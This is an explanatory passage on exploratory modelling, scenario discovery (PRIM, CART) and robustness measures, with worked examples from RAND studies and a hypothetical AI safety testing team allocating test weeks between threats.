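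Surprising results deserve suspicion. Hodges warns that when a bad model contradicts what people believed, the cause is usually an error in the data or code, or a side effect of one particular assumption. Exploratory modelers also lack agreed quality standards. RAND's study noted in 2003 that there were no widely accepted standards for judging a program that generates futures. Twenty years later, the abstract of *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models* was still proposing guidelines, on the grounds that most of the classic tests do not go far enough for models not closely fitted to data.

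### Sampling the futures

With two uncertainties and four values for each, the team can run every combination. This is called a full grid, or full factorial design, but it grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Ten uncertainties with four values each give 1,048,576 futures, which would take twelve days for each plan at one run a second. A grid also skips everything between its values, so the one above contains no future in which b is 60.

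Changing one factor at a time from a central case can miss failures that occur only when several factors change together. In the ten-week example, suppose the team starts with the A-heavy plan in the mildest future, where b is 10, h is 1 and the loss is 4.0. Raising only b to 40 brings the loss to 11.5, and raising only h to 8 brings it to 9.9. Both losses are well below the threshold of 20, so the plan looks safe, but raising b and h together brings the loss to 35.1. The guide to TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for exploring transport models, recommends one-factor tests for finding bugs but advises analysts to vary many factors at once when they explore.

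Latin hypercube sampling is the usual way to do this without a full grid. To draw 100 futures, the computer cuts each factor's range into 100 equal slices, takes one value from each slice, and combines the factors' values at random. This covers each range evenly, and adding another factor does not require more futures. A Latin hypercube of four futures from the team's 16 might pair a b of 10 with an h of 4, 20 with 1, 40 with 8 and 80 with 2. Each value appears exactly once, but the other 12 combinations are missing, including the worst, where b is 80 and h is 8. A larger sample shrinks such gaps but does not rule them out, so a plan that fails only in a small region may still succeed in every sampled future.

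Analysts therefore often sample broadly at first and then search where a plan seems weak. For some models, such as the one in the ten-week example, they can find each plan's worst loss by testing a single future. The loss in that example always rises when b or h rises, so it is greatest where both are highest. Bankes cautions that a less regular model's output can jump abruptly between the extremes, and testing only the ends of each input's range would miss the jumps.

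Free software can do most of this. EMA Workbench (2026), a Python library for exploratory modelling and analysis (EMA), designs the runs, carries them out and connects to models in Excel and in the simulation packages Vensim and NetLogo. Its *samplers* module offers full grids, Latin hypercubes and random draws. In the library's tutorial, copied in notebook.community's *Open exploration*, analysts generate 1,000 futures and five plans, with Latin hypercube sampling as the default. The software runs every plan in every future, 5,000 runs in all, so that analysts can compare the plans under identical conditions. The library calls a future a "scenario" and a plan a "policy".

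The number of sampled futures in which a plan fails is easy to misread as a probability of failure.

### Choosing the ranges

Even a million runs reveal nothing about futures outside the chosen ranges, so choosing them is the step most open to error.

Lempert and colleagues give an example in which the range considered for one uncertain input determined the answer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism, and in 2007 it renewed the guarantee. One question about the renewal was whether it would cost taxpayers money or save it. That depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate property owners who had no insurance when an attack came. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed no compensation and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts could not predict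 what a future Congress would do either, so they varied the compensation from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any figure above zero would have changed the two agencies' answer.

Ranges cannot be as wide as possible, because a plan will fail somewhere in a set that includes every imaginable future. In RAND's study, a future is plausible if no available information refutes it. That information can be a law of nature, a judgement about limits, or a known link between factors, such as one never being large when another is small. The study's example of a limit is that the world economy is unlikely to grow by more than 4% a year on average for a century. Analysts can keep a doubtful future at first and examine it closely only if the decision turns out to depend on it.

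Information about AI capabilities goes out of date quickly, as the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 showed in 2026. It consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March with the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

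Suppose a team planning its tests that spring had needed a range for the best score by the end of the year. A range of 0 to 20% would have looked generous, since its upper end was more than twenty times the current best. In the summer the range still seemed safe on the standard setup, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder. By September it was far too narrow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it needed the adapted setup to do so; on the standard one it scored 70.3%.

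The gap between the setups shows that the team would have needed another item on its list of uncertainties. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much these two features helped GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker will use whatever setup works best, so a team that knows only the standard score may greatly underestimate what the attacker can do.

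The setup also changes how much other factors matter. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort. A team that varied effort only on the adapted setup would have concluded that effort hardly matters.

ARC Prize, which knew the benchmark best, was also wrong about it. Before the launch, it expected that even an AI system able to solve the games might need many more actions than a person. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

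A high score on puzzle games does not make a model dangerous, but ranges for more dangerous capabilities can go out of date in the same way. For a benchmark score, the team can easily avoid this by using the whole scale from 0 to 100%, as RAND's analysts did with compensation.

The harm from an unfamiliar threat has no such upper limit, so in the ten-week example the team has to choose one for b and defend it. If the team had stopped at 20, the A-heavy and even plans would have passed in every future, and only the B-heavy plan would have failed in any. The team's actual range, from 10 to 80, spans a factor of eight, while the two specialists' estimates for the pathogen scenario differed by a factor of a hundred. To cover a disagreement that large, b would have to range from 10 to 1,000. When b is 1,000, only the B-heavy plan can pass, and only if h is 1.

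## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

After a team has run a plan through many futures and counted the failures, scenario discovery looks for what the failures have in common. Analysts mark each future as a failure or a success, then use an algorithm to find a few simple conditions that hold in most of the failures and few of the successes. "Scenario" here means the set of futures that meet those conditions (the failure region), not a threat scenario.

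RAND researchers developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s as an alternative to planning with written scenarios, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). People who write scenarios by hand usually start by cutting a long list of uncertain factors down to a few, as the Government Office for Science did with its six uncertainties. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen object that this discards interesting combinations before anyone has seen what they lead to (*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, 2016). In scenario discovery, analysts vary all the factors first and drop the unimportant ones only after seeing the results.

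### Marking the failures

The table shows each plan's loss in all 16 futures of the ten-week example. Here b is the harm from B if the team misses it, and h is the number of weeks of testing needed to halve that harm. Losses above the failure threshold of 20 are in bold.

| b | h | A-heavy (8 and 2) | Even (5 and 5) | B-heavy (2 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
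| 10 | 4 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 18.3 | 17.2 | **22.0** |
| 40 | 1 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 2 | **21.5** | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| 40 | 4 | **29.8** | **21.1** | **22.0** |
| 40 | 8 | **35.1** | **30.2** | **32.0** |
| 80 | 1 | **21.5** | 6.7 | 12.3 |
| 80 | 2 | **41.5** | 18.4 | 17.0 |
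| 80 | 4 | **58.1** | **37.9** | **32.0** |
| 80 | 8 | **68.8** | **56.1** | **52.0** |

The A-heavy plan fails in 7 futures, the even plan in 4 and the B-heavy plan in 5. Marking each future only as a pass or a failure ignores the size of the loss, so a loss of 21.1 counts the same as one of 68.8. The counts are also sensitive to the threshold. If the team counted only losses above 22 as failures, the three plans would fail in 5, 3 and 3 futures. A team that cannot justify its exact threshold should repeat the search with a few others.

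### Density, coverage and simplicity

A useful failure region contains mostly failures and leaves few of them out. Analysts measure this with two fractions:

- Density = failures in the region ÷ all futures in the region
- Coverage = failures in the region ÷ all failures

For the A-heavy plan, the region "b is at least 40" contains 8 futures, 7 of them failures. Its density is 7/8, or 88%, and its coverage is 7/7, or 100%. The narrower region "b is 80" contains 4 futures, all failures, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only 4/7, or 57%. Narrowing a region usually raises density and lowers coverage. The set of all 16 futures has 100% coverage but doesn't help the team identify the conditions under which the plan fails.

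The region also has to be simple enough for people to use. Analysts have no agreed measure of simplicity, so they usually count the conditions. Ter Horst and colleagues pass on advice from the scenario planner Peter Schwartz to use no more than three or four regions, each defined by two or three uncertainties.

### The Patient Rule Induction Method

Most analysts search for failure regions with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 as a general way to find the parts of a dataset where some variable is unusually high. It describes each region as a box, meaning a range of values for each factor. The search runs as follows:

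1. Start with a box around all the futures.
2. For each factor, consider cutting a thin slice off the low end of the box or the high end. For a factor with categories, such as the type of attacker, consider removing each category.
3. Cut the slice whose removal leaves the highest density in the box.
4. Repeat until the box contains only some minimum number of futures.
5. Try pasting thin slices back on, as long as this does not lower the density.
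6. Look back over the whole series of boxes and choose one.

The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, typically 5 or 10% of the futures still in the box, so one bad cut does little damage. The ten-week example has only four values per factor, so each slice has to be much thicker. For the A-heavy plan, the search goes like this:

| Cut | Box that remains | Failures / futures | Density | Coverage |
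|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All futures | 7/16 | 44% | 100% |
| b = 10 | b at least 20 | 7/12 | 58% | 100% |
| b = 20 | b at least 40 | 7/8 | 88% | 100% |
| h = 1 | b at least 40, h at least 2 | 6/6 | 100% | 86% |

The algorithm has four possible first cuts. Removing b = 10 leaves 7 failures in 12 futures, removing h = 1 leaves 6, removing h = 8 leaves 5 and removing b = 80 leaves 3. The algorithm removes b = 10 because that leaves the most failures, and it removes b = 20 next for the same reason.

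In the last step, removing either h = 1 or b = 40 would leave a box containing only failures, although removing b = 40 would shrink the box to 4 futures and reduce coverage to 57%. The simplest rule ranks the two cuts equally. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested more lenient rules, one of which divides the rise in density by the number of futures lost. Both cuts raise density by 12.5 percentage points, but removing h = 1 loses 2 futures and removing b = 40 loses 4, so this rule selects h = 1 for removal. Pasting then changes nothing, because restoring h = 1 would lower the density to 7/8 and restoring b = 20 would lower it to 6/9.

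The analyst still has to choose between the last two boxes. The box "b is at least 40" contains every failure and one false alarm, the future where b is 40 and h is 1. Adding the condition "h is at least 2" removes the false alarm but also excludes a real failure, the future where b is 80 and h is 1. A safety team would probably choose the simpler box, since missing a failure is likely to be worse for it than a false alarm.

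### What the conditions tell the team

For the even plan, the search first removes the futures with b = 10 or b = 20, then those with h = 1 or h = 2. This leaves the box "b at least 40 and h at least 4". All 4 futures in the box are failures, so density is 100%, and no failures lie outside it, so coverage is also 100%.

The even plan therefore fails only if B is both severe and hard to test. Its loss stays below the threshold if b is 20 or less, even when h is 8, or if h is 2 or less, even when b is 80. The team needs to establish only one of these conditions to know that the plan is safe. If testing for the pathogen turns out to be quick, the specialists need not settle their argument about how bad it would be. Evidence on h may also be much easier to get, because the team could spend its first week on B and see how fast it finds problems, but a week of testing won't show how much harm an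 unprecedented attack would do.

The A-heavy plan fails under different conditions. It gives B only two weeks, so quick testing rarely prevents failure, and whether the plan fails depends almost entirely on whether B is severe.

These conditions summarise the team's runs, and the edges of the box are less certain than they look. Between the grid's values, the even plan also fails outside the box, where b is 30 and h is 8 (a loss of 23.7) and where b is 60 and h is 3 (a loss of 23.1). The edges also depend on the range tested. If the team had let b go up to 160, the even plan would have failed there with h at only 2, and "h at least 4" would no longer have caught every failure.

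### Classification trees

The main alternative to PRIM is the classification and regression tree (CART). It splits the whole set of futures in two with a single condition, then splits each part again, and so on, whereas PRIM shrinks one box. At each step, CART chooses the split that leaves failures and successes least mixed within the parts, as measured by Gini impurity. If a share f of the futures in a group are failures, the group's Gini impurity is 1 − f² − (1 − f)². A group of only failures or only successes scores 0, and an even mixture scores 0.5.

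For the A-heavy plan, the full set of 16 futures has an impurity of 0.49. The best first split separates the futures where b is 20 or less, in which the plan always succeeds, from those where b is 40 or more, which have an impurity of 0.22. In the second group, the tree then splits off the two futures where h is 1 and separates them by b. It ends with two failure regions, "b at least 40 and h at least 2" and "b is 80 and h is 1". Together they have perfect density and coverage, but the second contains only one future.

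Torres Lahoz, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, summarise earlier comparisons as finding that CART often does better than PRIM on density and coverage but can need an unworkable number of regions, which is the usual complaint about trees. The analyst can simplify a tree by limiting its depth or setting a minimum size for each group, but does not get PRIM's long series of boxes to choose from. One clear advantage of trees is that they can sort futures into more than two classes at once. A testing team could use one to separate the futures where it misses a cyberattack from those where it misses a pathogen. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted PRIM to do this too, but found that no method was clearly best and suggested running several on the same data.

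### A renewable energy policy

Bryant and Lempert's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010) is the standard example. They studied a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and asked under what conditions it would be unacceptably expensive. The answer depended on nine uncertain factors, such as the supply of cheap biomass (plant material used to make fuel), the cost of turning it into fuel and how strongly drivers respond to prices. They used Latin hypercube sampling to produce 882 futures and ran an existing energy market model in each. The policy cost too much in 89 of them, about 10%.

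EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on their data, with slightly different numerical results. PRIM peels off 10% of the remaining futures at a time until it reaches a box that contains only failures. By then the box needs six conditions and covers just 51% of the failures. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in going back to an earlier, larger box, with 67 failures among 87 futures. That gives a density of 77% and a coverage of 75%, with four conditions:

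- The supply of cheap biomass is below about 756 million tons, in a range from 450 to 1,000.
- Once the cheap supply runs out, further biomass costs at least $150 a ton, in a range from $90 to $200.
- Drivers respond weakly to prices, so that a 10% rise in the price of transport cuts demand by about 4% at most.
- Producing the fuel costs at least $73 per unit, in a range from $67 to $134.

The last condition looks doubtful, because it excludes less than a tenth of the range. PRIM can easily pick up conditions like this by chance, since it tries many cuts and keeps whichever looks best. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes two checks that Bryant added to his own version of the software.

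One way to check the conditions is to repeat the search on random samples of the futures and see which conditions reappear. In the tutorial, the three conditions on biomass supply, biomass price and drivers' response appeared in all ten samples, and the condition on production cost appeared in nine. Two factors outside the chosen box each appeared in two samples.

The other check tests whether a condition improves the box more than chance would. Without the condition on production cost, the box has 68 failures among 95 futures, a density of 72%. With it, the box has 67 failures among 87 futures. If the condition made no difference, a box of 87 futures would still contain at least 67 failures about 16% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. Analysts call this figure a "quasi-p-value" because PRIM chose the condition using the same data, which makes the condition look better than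 it is.

The two checks give conflicting results for production cost, and the tutorial drops that condition. Dropping it lowers density from 77% to 72%, raises coverage slightly to 76%, and leaves a description simple enough for a legislator to remember: the policy becomes too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the substitute is costly and drivers don't cut back on driving. The description leaves out the other six factors, including both oil supply factors.

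The box leaves out 21 failures, nearly a quarter of the total. A search for a second box among the remaining 787 futures found none that met the required standard, so these failures have no simple explanation in terms of the nine factors.

PRIM gives a more useful answer here than CART, which divides the same data into eight groups. CART's best group has only two conditions, on the price of further biomass and the response of drivers, with a density of 64% and a coverage of 61%. Adding the next best group raises coverage to 83% but lowers density to 57%. The tree leaves out the supply of cheap biomass, one of PRIM's three most reliable conditions, but it does split on how much fuel a ton of biomass yields, which reappeared in only two of PRIM's ten samples.

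### Sacramento's transport plan

Under a California law of 2008, regional planners have to meet targets for greenhouse gas emissions. The Sacramento Area Council of Governments worked with RAND to stress-test its 2016 transport plan, a study that Lempert, Syme and colleagues (2020) published as *Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios*. Smith (2019), in *Sacramento Area Council of Governments Peer Review*, gives the details. The plan succeeded only if it met all four of these daily targets:

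- less than 16,400 metric tons of greenhouse gases from all passenger vehicles
- less than 13,100 metric tons by the narrower calculation that the law requires
- more than 11.8 million trips by the region's residents
- more than 3.75 million trips by people on low and middle incomes

The analysts varied seven factors over 10,000 futures, including the price of petrol (from $1 to $8 a gallon) and employment growth (from 21% to 61%). The plan met all four targets in 12% of the futures. Smith warns that this is not a 12% chance of success, because the analysts assumed nothing about how likely each future was. According to SSTI's *Planning for an uncertain future* (2020), the plan met the law's emissions standard in about 80% of futures but the mobility goal in only about 30%, and the two goals often conflicted.

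The plan failed in 88% of futures, so almost any box would have contained mostly failures, and finding one would have been of little use to the planners. The analysts instead searched for the conditions under which the plan succeeded. It met its targets when petrol was cheap, cars were efficient, employment growth was neither very high nor very low, and residents' driving responded strongly to its cost. The future share of electric vehicles mattered much less, as did whether millennials would go on driving less than older generations as they aged. Specialists could have debated either question without changing the verdict on the plan. The same may be true of some arguments about AI threats, and a team could find out which before spending weeks trying to settle them.

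Part of the result comes from how the law counts emissions. The calculation includes only the extra driving that follows from changes in land use, and ignores fuel prices, fuel efficiency and new technology. If employment grows too fast, the plan exceeds the legal limit however clean the cars are. Similarly, a testing team that adopts a regulator's measure of harm could find a failure region that depends as much on how harm is measured as on the threat.

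Lempert and colleagues used a much simpler model than the council's own. It divided residents into 450 groups by age, income, housing density and distance from public transport. They calibrated it to a single run of the council's detailed travel model. It had no map of the road network and little feedback between parts of the system. Planners from other agencies who reviewed the work welcomed it as a step forward but pointed out these limits. They also thought the council's board would want a crisp message rather than the details of 10,000 runs.

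### Slanted and scattered failures

A box has straight sides that line up with the factors, but real failure regions often don't. In the ten-week example, the B-heavy plan's failures form a staircase. The plan fails only when h is 8 if b is 20, but when h is 4 or more if b is 40 or 80. The box "b at least 40 and h at least 4" has perfect density but covers only 4 of the 5 failures. Extending it to b of 20 covers all 5 but also includes one success.

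The simplest remedy is to use more boxes. After finding one, the analyst removes the futures inside it and searches the rest, which also works when failures form separate clusters. For the B-heavy plan, the next search would find the one remaining failure. But each extra box makes the description harder to remember, and a second box around a single future is hardly worth adding. PRIM can also merge two separate clusters into one large box without warning, so analysts need to plot the futures to check for this.

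Another remedy is to tilt the box, as a variant called PCA-PRIM does by first rotating the data so that its main directions line up with the sides of the box. Each condition then limits a weighted sum of several factors. ter Horst and colleagues give an invented example: 0.6 times GDP growth, minus 0.4 times the fuel price, plus 1.2 times investment risk, is at most 2.5. Few decision-makers could check that against what they know. A single rotation also can't follow a boundary that bends or changes direction.

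To test how much tilting helps, they ran three algorithms on the same two artificial failure regions, a rectangle turned by 45 degrees and a barbell. Each region had 10,000 points and some noise at the edges. The third algorithm, HHCART(D), is a decision tree that can make slanted cuts.

| Algorithm | Rectangle: boxes or regions | Coverage / density | Barbell: boxes or regions | Coverage / density |
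|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 1 | 79% / 80% | 2 | 68% / 93% |
| CART | 3 | 70% / 86% | 4 | 77% / 90% |
| HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% / 84% | 1 | 88% / 79% |

The rectangle should have been easy for HHCART(D), since four slanted lines describe it exactly, but it never found them. It makes the single cut that helps most at each step and considers only a limited set of directions. On the barbell, it covered the most failures with one region, but that region took four slanted rules to describe. The three researchers conclude that PRIM is still the best choice for scenario discovery. The tests support this only for simple shapes with two factors, and the researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand from a longer series, as an analyst would. Still, the tests suggest that a somewhat inaccurate box is often better than an accurate description that is too complicated to use.

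### Searches that go astray

PRIM chooses the best next step without looking further ahead, so it may miss the best box overall. In the A-heavy search, for example, an algorithm that broke the tie by cutting b = 40 would have finished with 57% coverage. Pasting would not have corrected this, because restoring b = 40 lowers the density. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, reduce the problem by running PRIM many times on random samples of the futures, each time with a random subset of the factors. The analyst then keeps only the boxes that no other box beats on both density and coverage.

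Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, attributes the difficulty to PRIM's focus on density. Analysts want density, coverage and simplicity together, but with PRIM they have to deal with coverage and simplicity afterwards.

Categorical factors cause a different problem, which would affect AI testing directly because attackers and targets come in types. Removing one of three attacker types may remove a third of the futures at once, while a slice of a continuous factor removes 5%. The larger cut will often raise density more, so the simplest version of PRIM keeps cutting categories and discards failures unnecessarily. The lenient rules correct for this by accounting for how many futures each cut removes. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared the rules on a model of Europe's energy system with 46 uncertain factors of mixed types and 20,000 futures,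 and the lenient rules found boxes with higher density and higher coverage. A lenient rule is now the default in EMA Workbench.

### Too few runs

Thin slices contain few futures, so PRIM often chooses which slice to remove on very little evidence. Suppose a team has run 200 futures and the algorithm peels off 5% at a time. The first slice contains 10 futures. If 30% of the futures in that part of the range are failures, the team expects to see 3, but could easily see 1 or 5. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, give the expected squared error as μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the true share of failures in the slice and n is the number of futures in it. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10, or 0.021, which means a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The errors grow as peeling goes on and the slices contain fewer futures, so with few runs the final box depends largely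 on chance.

Torres Lahoz and colleagues mention a rule of thumb for how many runs are enough. The kth root of the number of runs, where k is the number of uncertain factors, should be at least 1.5 to 3. This root is roughly the number of values each factor would take in a full grid with the same number of runs. It is 2.1 for the renewable energy study and 3.7 for the Sacramento study. A study with ten factors needs 58 runs to reach 1.5, but 59,049 to reach 3. The rule rests on subjective judgement, and with a range this wide it gives little guidance on how many runs to do.

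If the model is fast, the team can solve this problem by doing more runs. For models that take hours per run, Arzamasov and Böhm propose training a second model to imitate the first. They train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the few runs the team has time for. The forest then predicts success or failure for many new futures, and PRIM searches these instead of the original runs. In tests on simulations of an electricity grid and on 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of runs needed by 75% on average. A later version of the paper, *REDS: Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios* (2019), names the method REDS.

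The imitation helps only if its errors are smaller than the sampling errors it replaces. A random forest trained on data with no failures in one part of the range will probably label that whole part safe, and PRIM will then analyze thousands of wrongly labeled cases. This is a particular danger for teams looking for rare catastrophes.

Adaptive sampling avoids some of this risk because every new result comes from the original model. The team does a few runs, looks at where the failures seem to begin, and does its next runs there. Sacramento's reviewers suggested starting with 50 runs and using them to choose 50 more. Torres Lahoz and colleagues automated the idea in a study of whether more vegetation would reduce stress among people in Copenhagen. After each run, their program redraws the PRIM box and picks the next future from the box's edges or interior, using a statistical model that predicts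 the results of untried runs from nearby ones.

In the ten-week example, the edge of the even plan's box lies between 20 and 40 for b and between 2 and 4 for h. A few runs in those gaps would find the failure where b is 30 and h is 8, which the grid missed. They would also show that the plan starts to fail at a b of about 24 when h is 8 and about 37 when h is 4. Adaptive schemes of this kind are unlikely to find a separate cluster of failures far from the first box, so the team still needs some runs spread across the whole range.

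## Comparing plans, choosing one and revising it

The ten-week team now knows that its even plan fails only if B is both severe and hard to test, while its A-heavy plan fails in nearly every future where B is severe. It still has to choose a plan, and it may be able to write a better one than the three it started with. Robust decision making (RDM) covers both tasks.

### The full cycle

RAND's analysts work through five steps:

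1. Frame the choice by listing the levers, uncertainties, relationships and measures. Start with at least one plan, often the one the organisation already favours.
2. Run every plan in a large set of futures.
3. Use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. Compare the plans, including what it would cost to avoid the failures.
5. Write new plans that deal with the failures, or add futures that the first set missed, and go back to step 2.

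*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical assessment of how RDM chooses between plans, describes an early example. Robalino and Lempert asked when governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon. The full range of possibilities was far too large to simulate, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 representative combinations of values, and the analysts then varied the five factors that mattered most. They found that subsidies could be worth adding if people's preferences differed and either the technology brought increasing returns as it spread or people learned about it as they adopted it. Because this result came from a limited set of futures, the last step was to search the full range for counterexamples. Any counterexample could lead to a new plan or a narrower set of plausible futures, and the analysis would start again.

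People repeat the cycle until they can accept the failures that remain, or until they run out of time or ideas. They still have to choose a plan themselves. Mogensen and Thorstad quote RDM's developers as saying that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few key trade-offs, which decision-makers then have to weigh. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, adds that the process should help the parties learn and build consensus.

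### A water plan for southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the water supplier with the 20% cost threshold, took a plan through the whole cycle with David Groves, Robert Lempert and other RAND analysts. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) summarises the work. In 2005 the agency got slightly more than half its water from the local groundwater basin, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. To supply a fast-growing population, it planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use more than sixfold by 2025. It was confident the plan would work in the climate it was used to, but had not considered the possible effects of climate change.

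The analysts ran WEAP, a simulation tool that balances water supply against demand, up to 2040. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined the projections of 21 climate models. These suggested that summers would warm by 0.1 to 2°C by 2030, and that winter precipitation could rise by roughly 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The scientists then generated hundreds of monthly weather sequences consistent with those trends.

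The main test used 200 futures, all with declining precipitation. They differed in how soon the agency finished its projects, how much water soaked into the ground, how new housing used water, how far climate change cut imports, and what everything cost. For each future, the analysts added up 35 years of supply costs and the cost of any shortages, which they priced at about two and a half times the current cost of imports. A total above $3.75 billion counted as a failure. In one failure, the total was $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages.

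The agency's plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely when three things happened together: precipitation fell a lot, climate change cut imports heavily, and less water percolated naturally into the groundwater basin.

The analysts then tested eight revised plans. Four only added measures at the start, such as capturing more storm water. In the other four, the agency also monitored its reserve, the gap between the water it could supply and the demand for it. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would invest in more efficient water use and capture more storm water. Adding only this rule to the original plan cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every measure at the start removed almost all the failures.

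MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a policy brief on adapting to climate change, reports that adaptive plans failed less often than their static versions. In one plan that it describes as particularly promising, the agency would expand a groundwater bank and speed up recycling immediately, then use the monitoring rule to decide on the remaining measures. This plan removed more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

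RAND left the final choice to the agency. Doing everything early would avoid the most failures, but it would also use up staff time and political goodwill, which the model did not account for. The agency expected many local sources to become cheaper than imports, so early investment would lower its costs as well as its risks. An AI testing team with a fixed budget will rarely have that advantage, because every week it adds to the pathogen scenario leaves a week less for the ransom scenario.

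As in the Sacramento study, the share of futures in which the plan failed is not a probability. The analysts also left out every future in which precipitation rises. According to a summary of the study by Uncertain Futures, the original plan makes the agency pay for more supply than it needs if conditions are wet and recycling works well. A test that uses only dry futures will tend to favour the plans that build most.

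MEDIATION also describes a less formal study of East Suffolk and Essex, one of the driest parts of England. Dessai and Hulme varied the climate assumptions one at a time and found that the existing 25-year water plan held up, mainly because its planners had already allowed for one of the drier climate models. When they looked at several factors together, they found that extreme conditions would require further investment.

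### Measuring robustness

RAND compared the water plans by counting failures, which is only one way to measure robustness. If L(p, f) is the loss of plan p in future f, T is the failure threshold and n is the number of futures, the most common measures are:

- Worst-case loss = the maximum of L(p, f) over all futures f
- Largest regret = the maximum over all futures f of [L(p, f) − the smallest L(q, f) among all plans q]
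- Share of futures passed = (the number of futures in which L(p, f) ≤ T) ÷ n

For the ten-week example, these give the following results, alongside a conventional choice based on a best guess and a simple average.

| Measure | A-heavy | Even | B-heavy | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the best guess (b = 10, h = 1) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 12.0 | A-heavy |
| Worst-case loss | 68.8 | 56.1 | 52.0 | B-heavy |
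| Largest regret | 26.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 | Even |
| Share of futures passed | 9/16 | 12/16 | 11/16 | Even |
| Average loss over the 16 futures | 23.0 | 16.2 | 19.7 | Even |

The A-heavy plan is best by 0.6 at the best guess, but it loses 26.1 more than the B-heavy plan if b is 80 and h is 4. The B-heavy plan has the smallest worst-case loss, but only because of the future where b is 80 and h is 8, in which all three plans fail badly. If the team had set the upper limit of b below about 52, the even plan would have been best on this measure too. Ranking plans by worst case therefore relies heavily on the end of a range, which is often the number the team can least justify.

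McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), explain such disagreements by breaking each measure into three decisions. The analyst first decides whether to use the losses as they are, convert them to regrets or reduce them to pass and fail. The analyst then chooses which futures count: the worst one, all of them, or something in between, such as the future at the 90th percentile of regret. If more than one future counts, the analyst also decides how to combine the results, for example by averaging them. Worst-case loss uses the raw loss from one future, while the share of futures passed uses pass-or-fail results from every future, so the two measures can favour different plans.

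Two measures tend to rank a pair of plans the same way if the measures are built alike, or if one plan does better than the other in most of the futures the measures use. If one plan does better in every future, the choice of measure doesn't affect their order. The measures disagree in the ten-week example because the B-heavy plan is the worst of the three in the mild futures and the best in the harshest. McPhail and colleagues tested this explanation on the water supply of southern Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine, and the results supported it.

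McPhail and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Lempert and Collins found that a regret measure, expected utility and a precautionary rule led to similar choices. Herman and colleagues found that the measure could change the choice significantly, although two regret measures tended to agree. Giuliani and Castelletti compared five classic rules, including worst case, best case, largest regret and the plain average. They concluded that decision-makers who use a rule that does not suit their preferences risk underestimating how well a system will perform.

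McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that suits the problem. A city must not run out of water, so its planners should count the futures in which supply meets demand. If they also worry about building expensive works that nobody needs, they can use a regret measure to account for that. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the extreme futures should get. A testing team whose managers consider some level of harm intolerable faces much the same problem as the city, so it could start with the share of futures in which a plan keeps harm below that level. That measure ignores how badly a plan fails, so the team should also report the worst-case loss.

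### Hidden probabilities

The share of futures that a plan passes implicitly relies on probabilities, because it equals the plan's probability of passing if every future is equally likely. Suppose the team drops the futures where h is 1 or 2, because its specialists think an unfamiliar threat is never that quick to test. The A-heavy and even plans each fail in 4 of the 8 remaining futures, so the even plan loses its lead over the A-heavy plan, although neither plan has changed.

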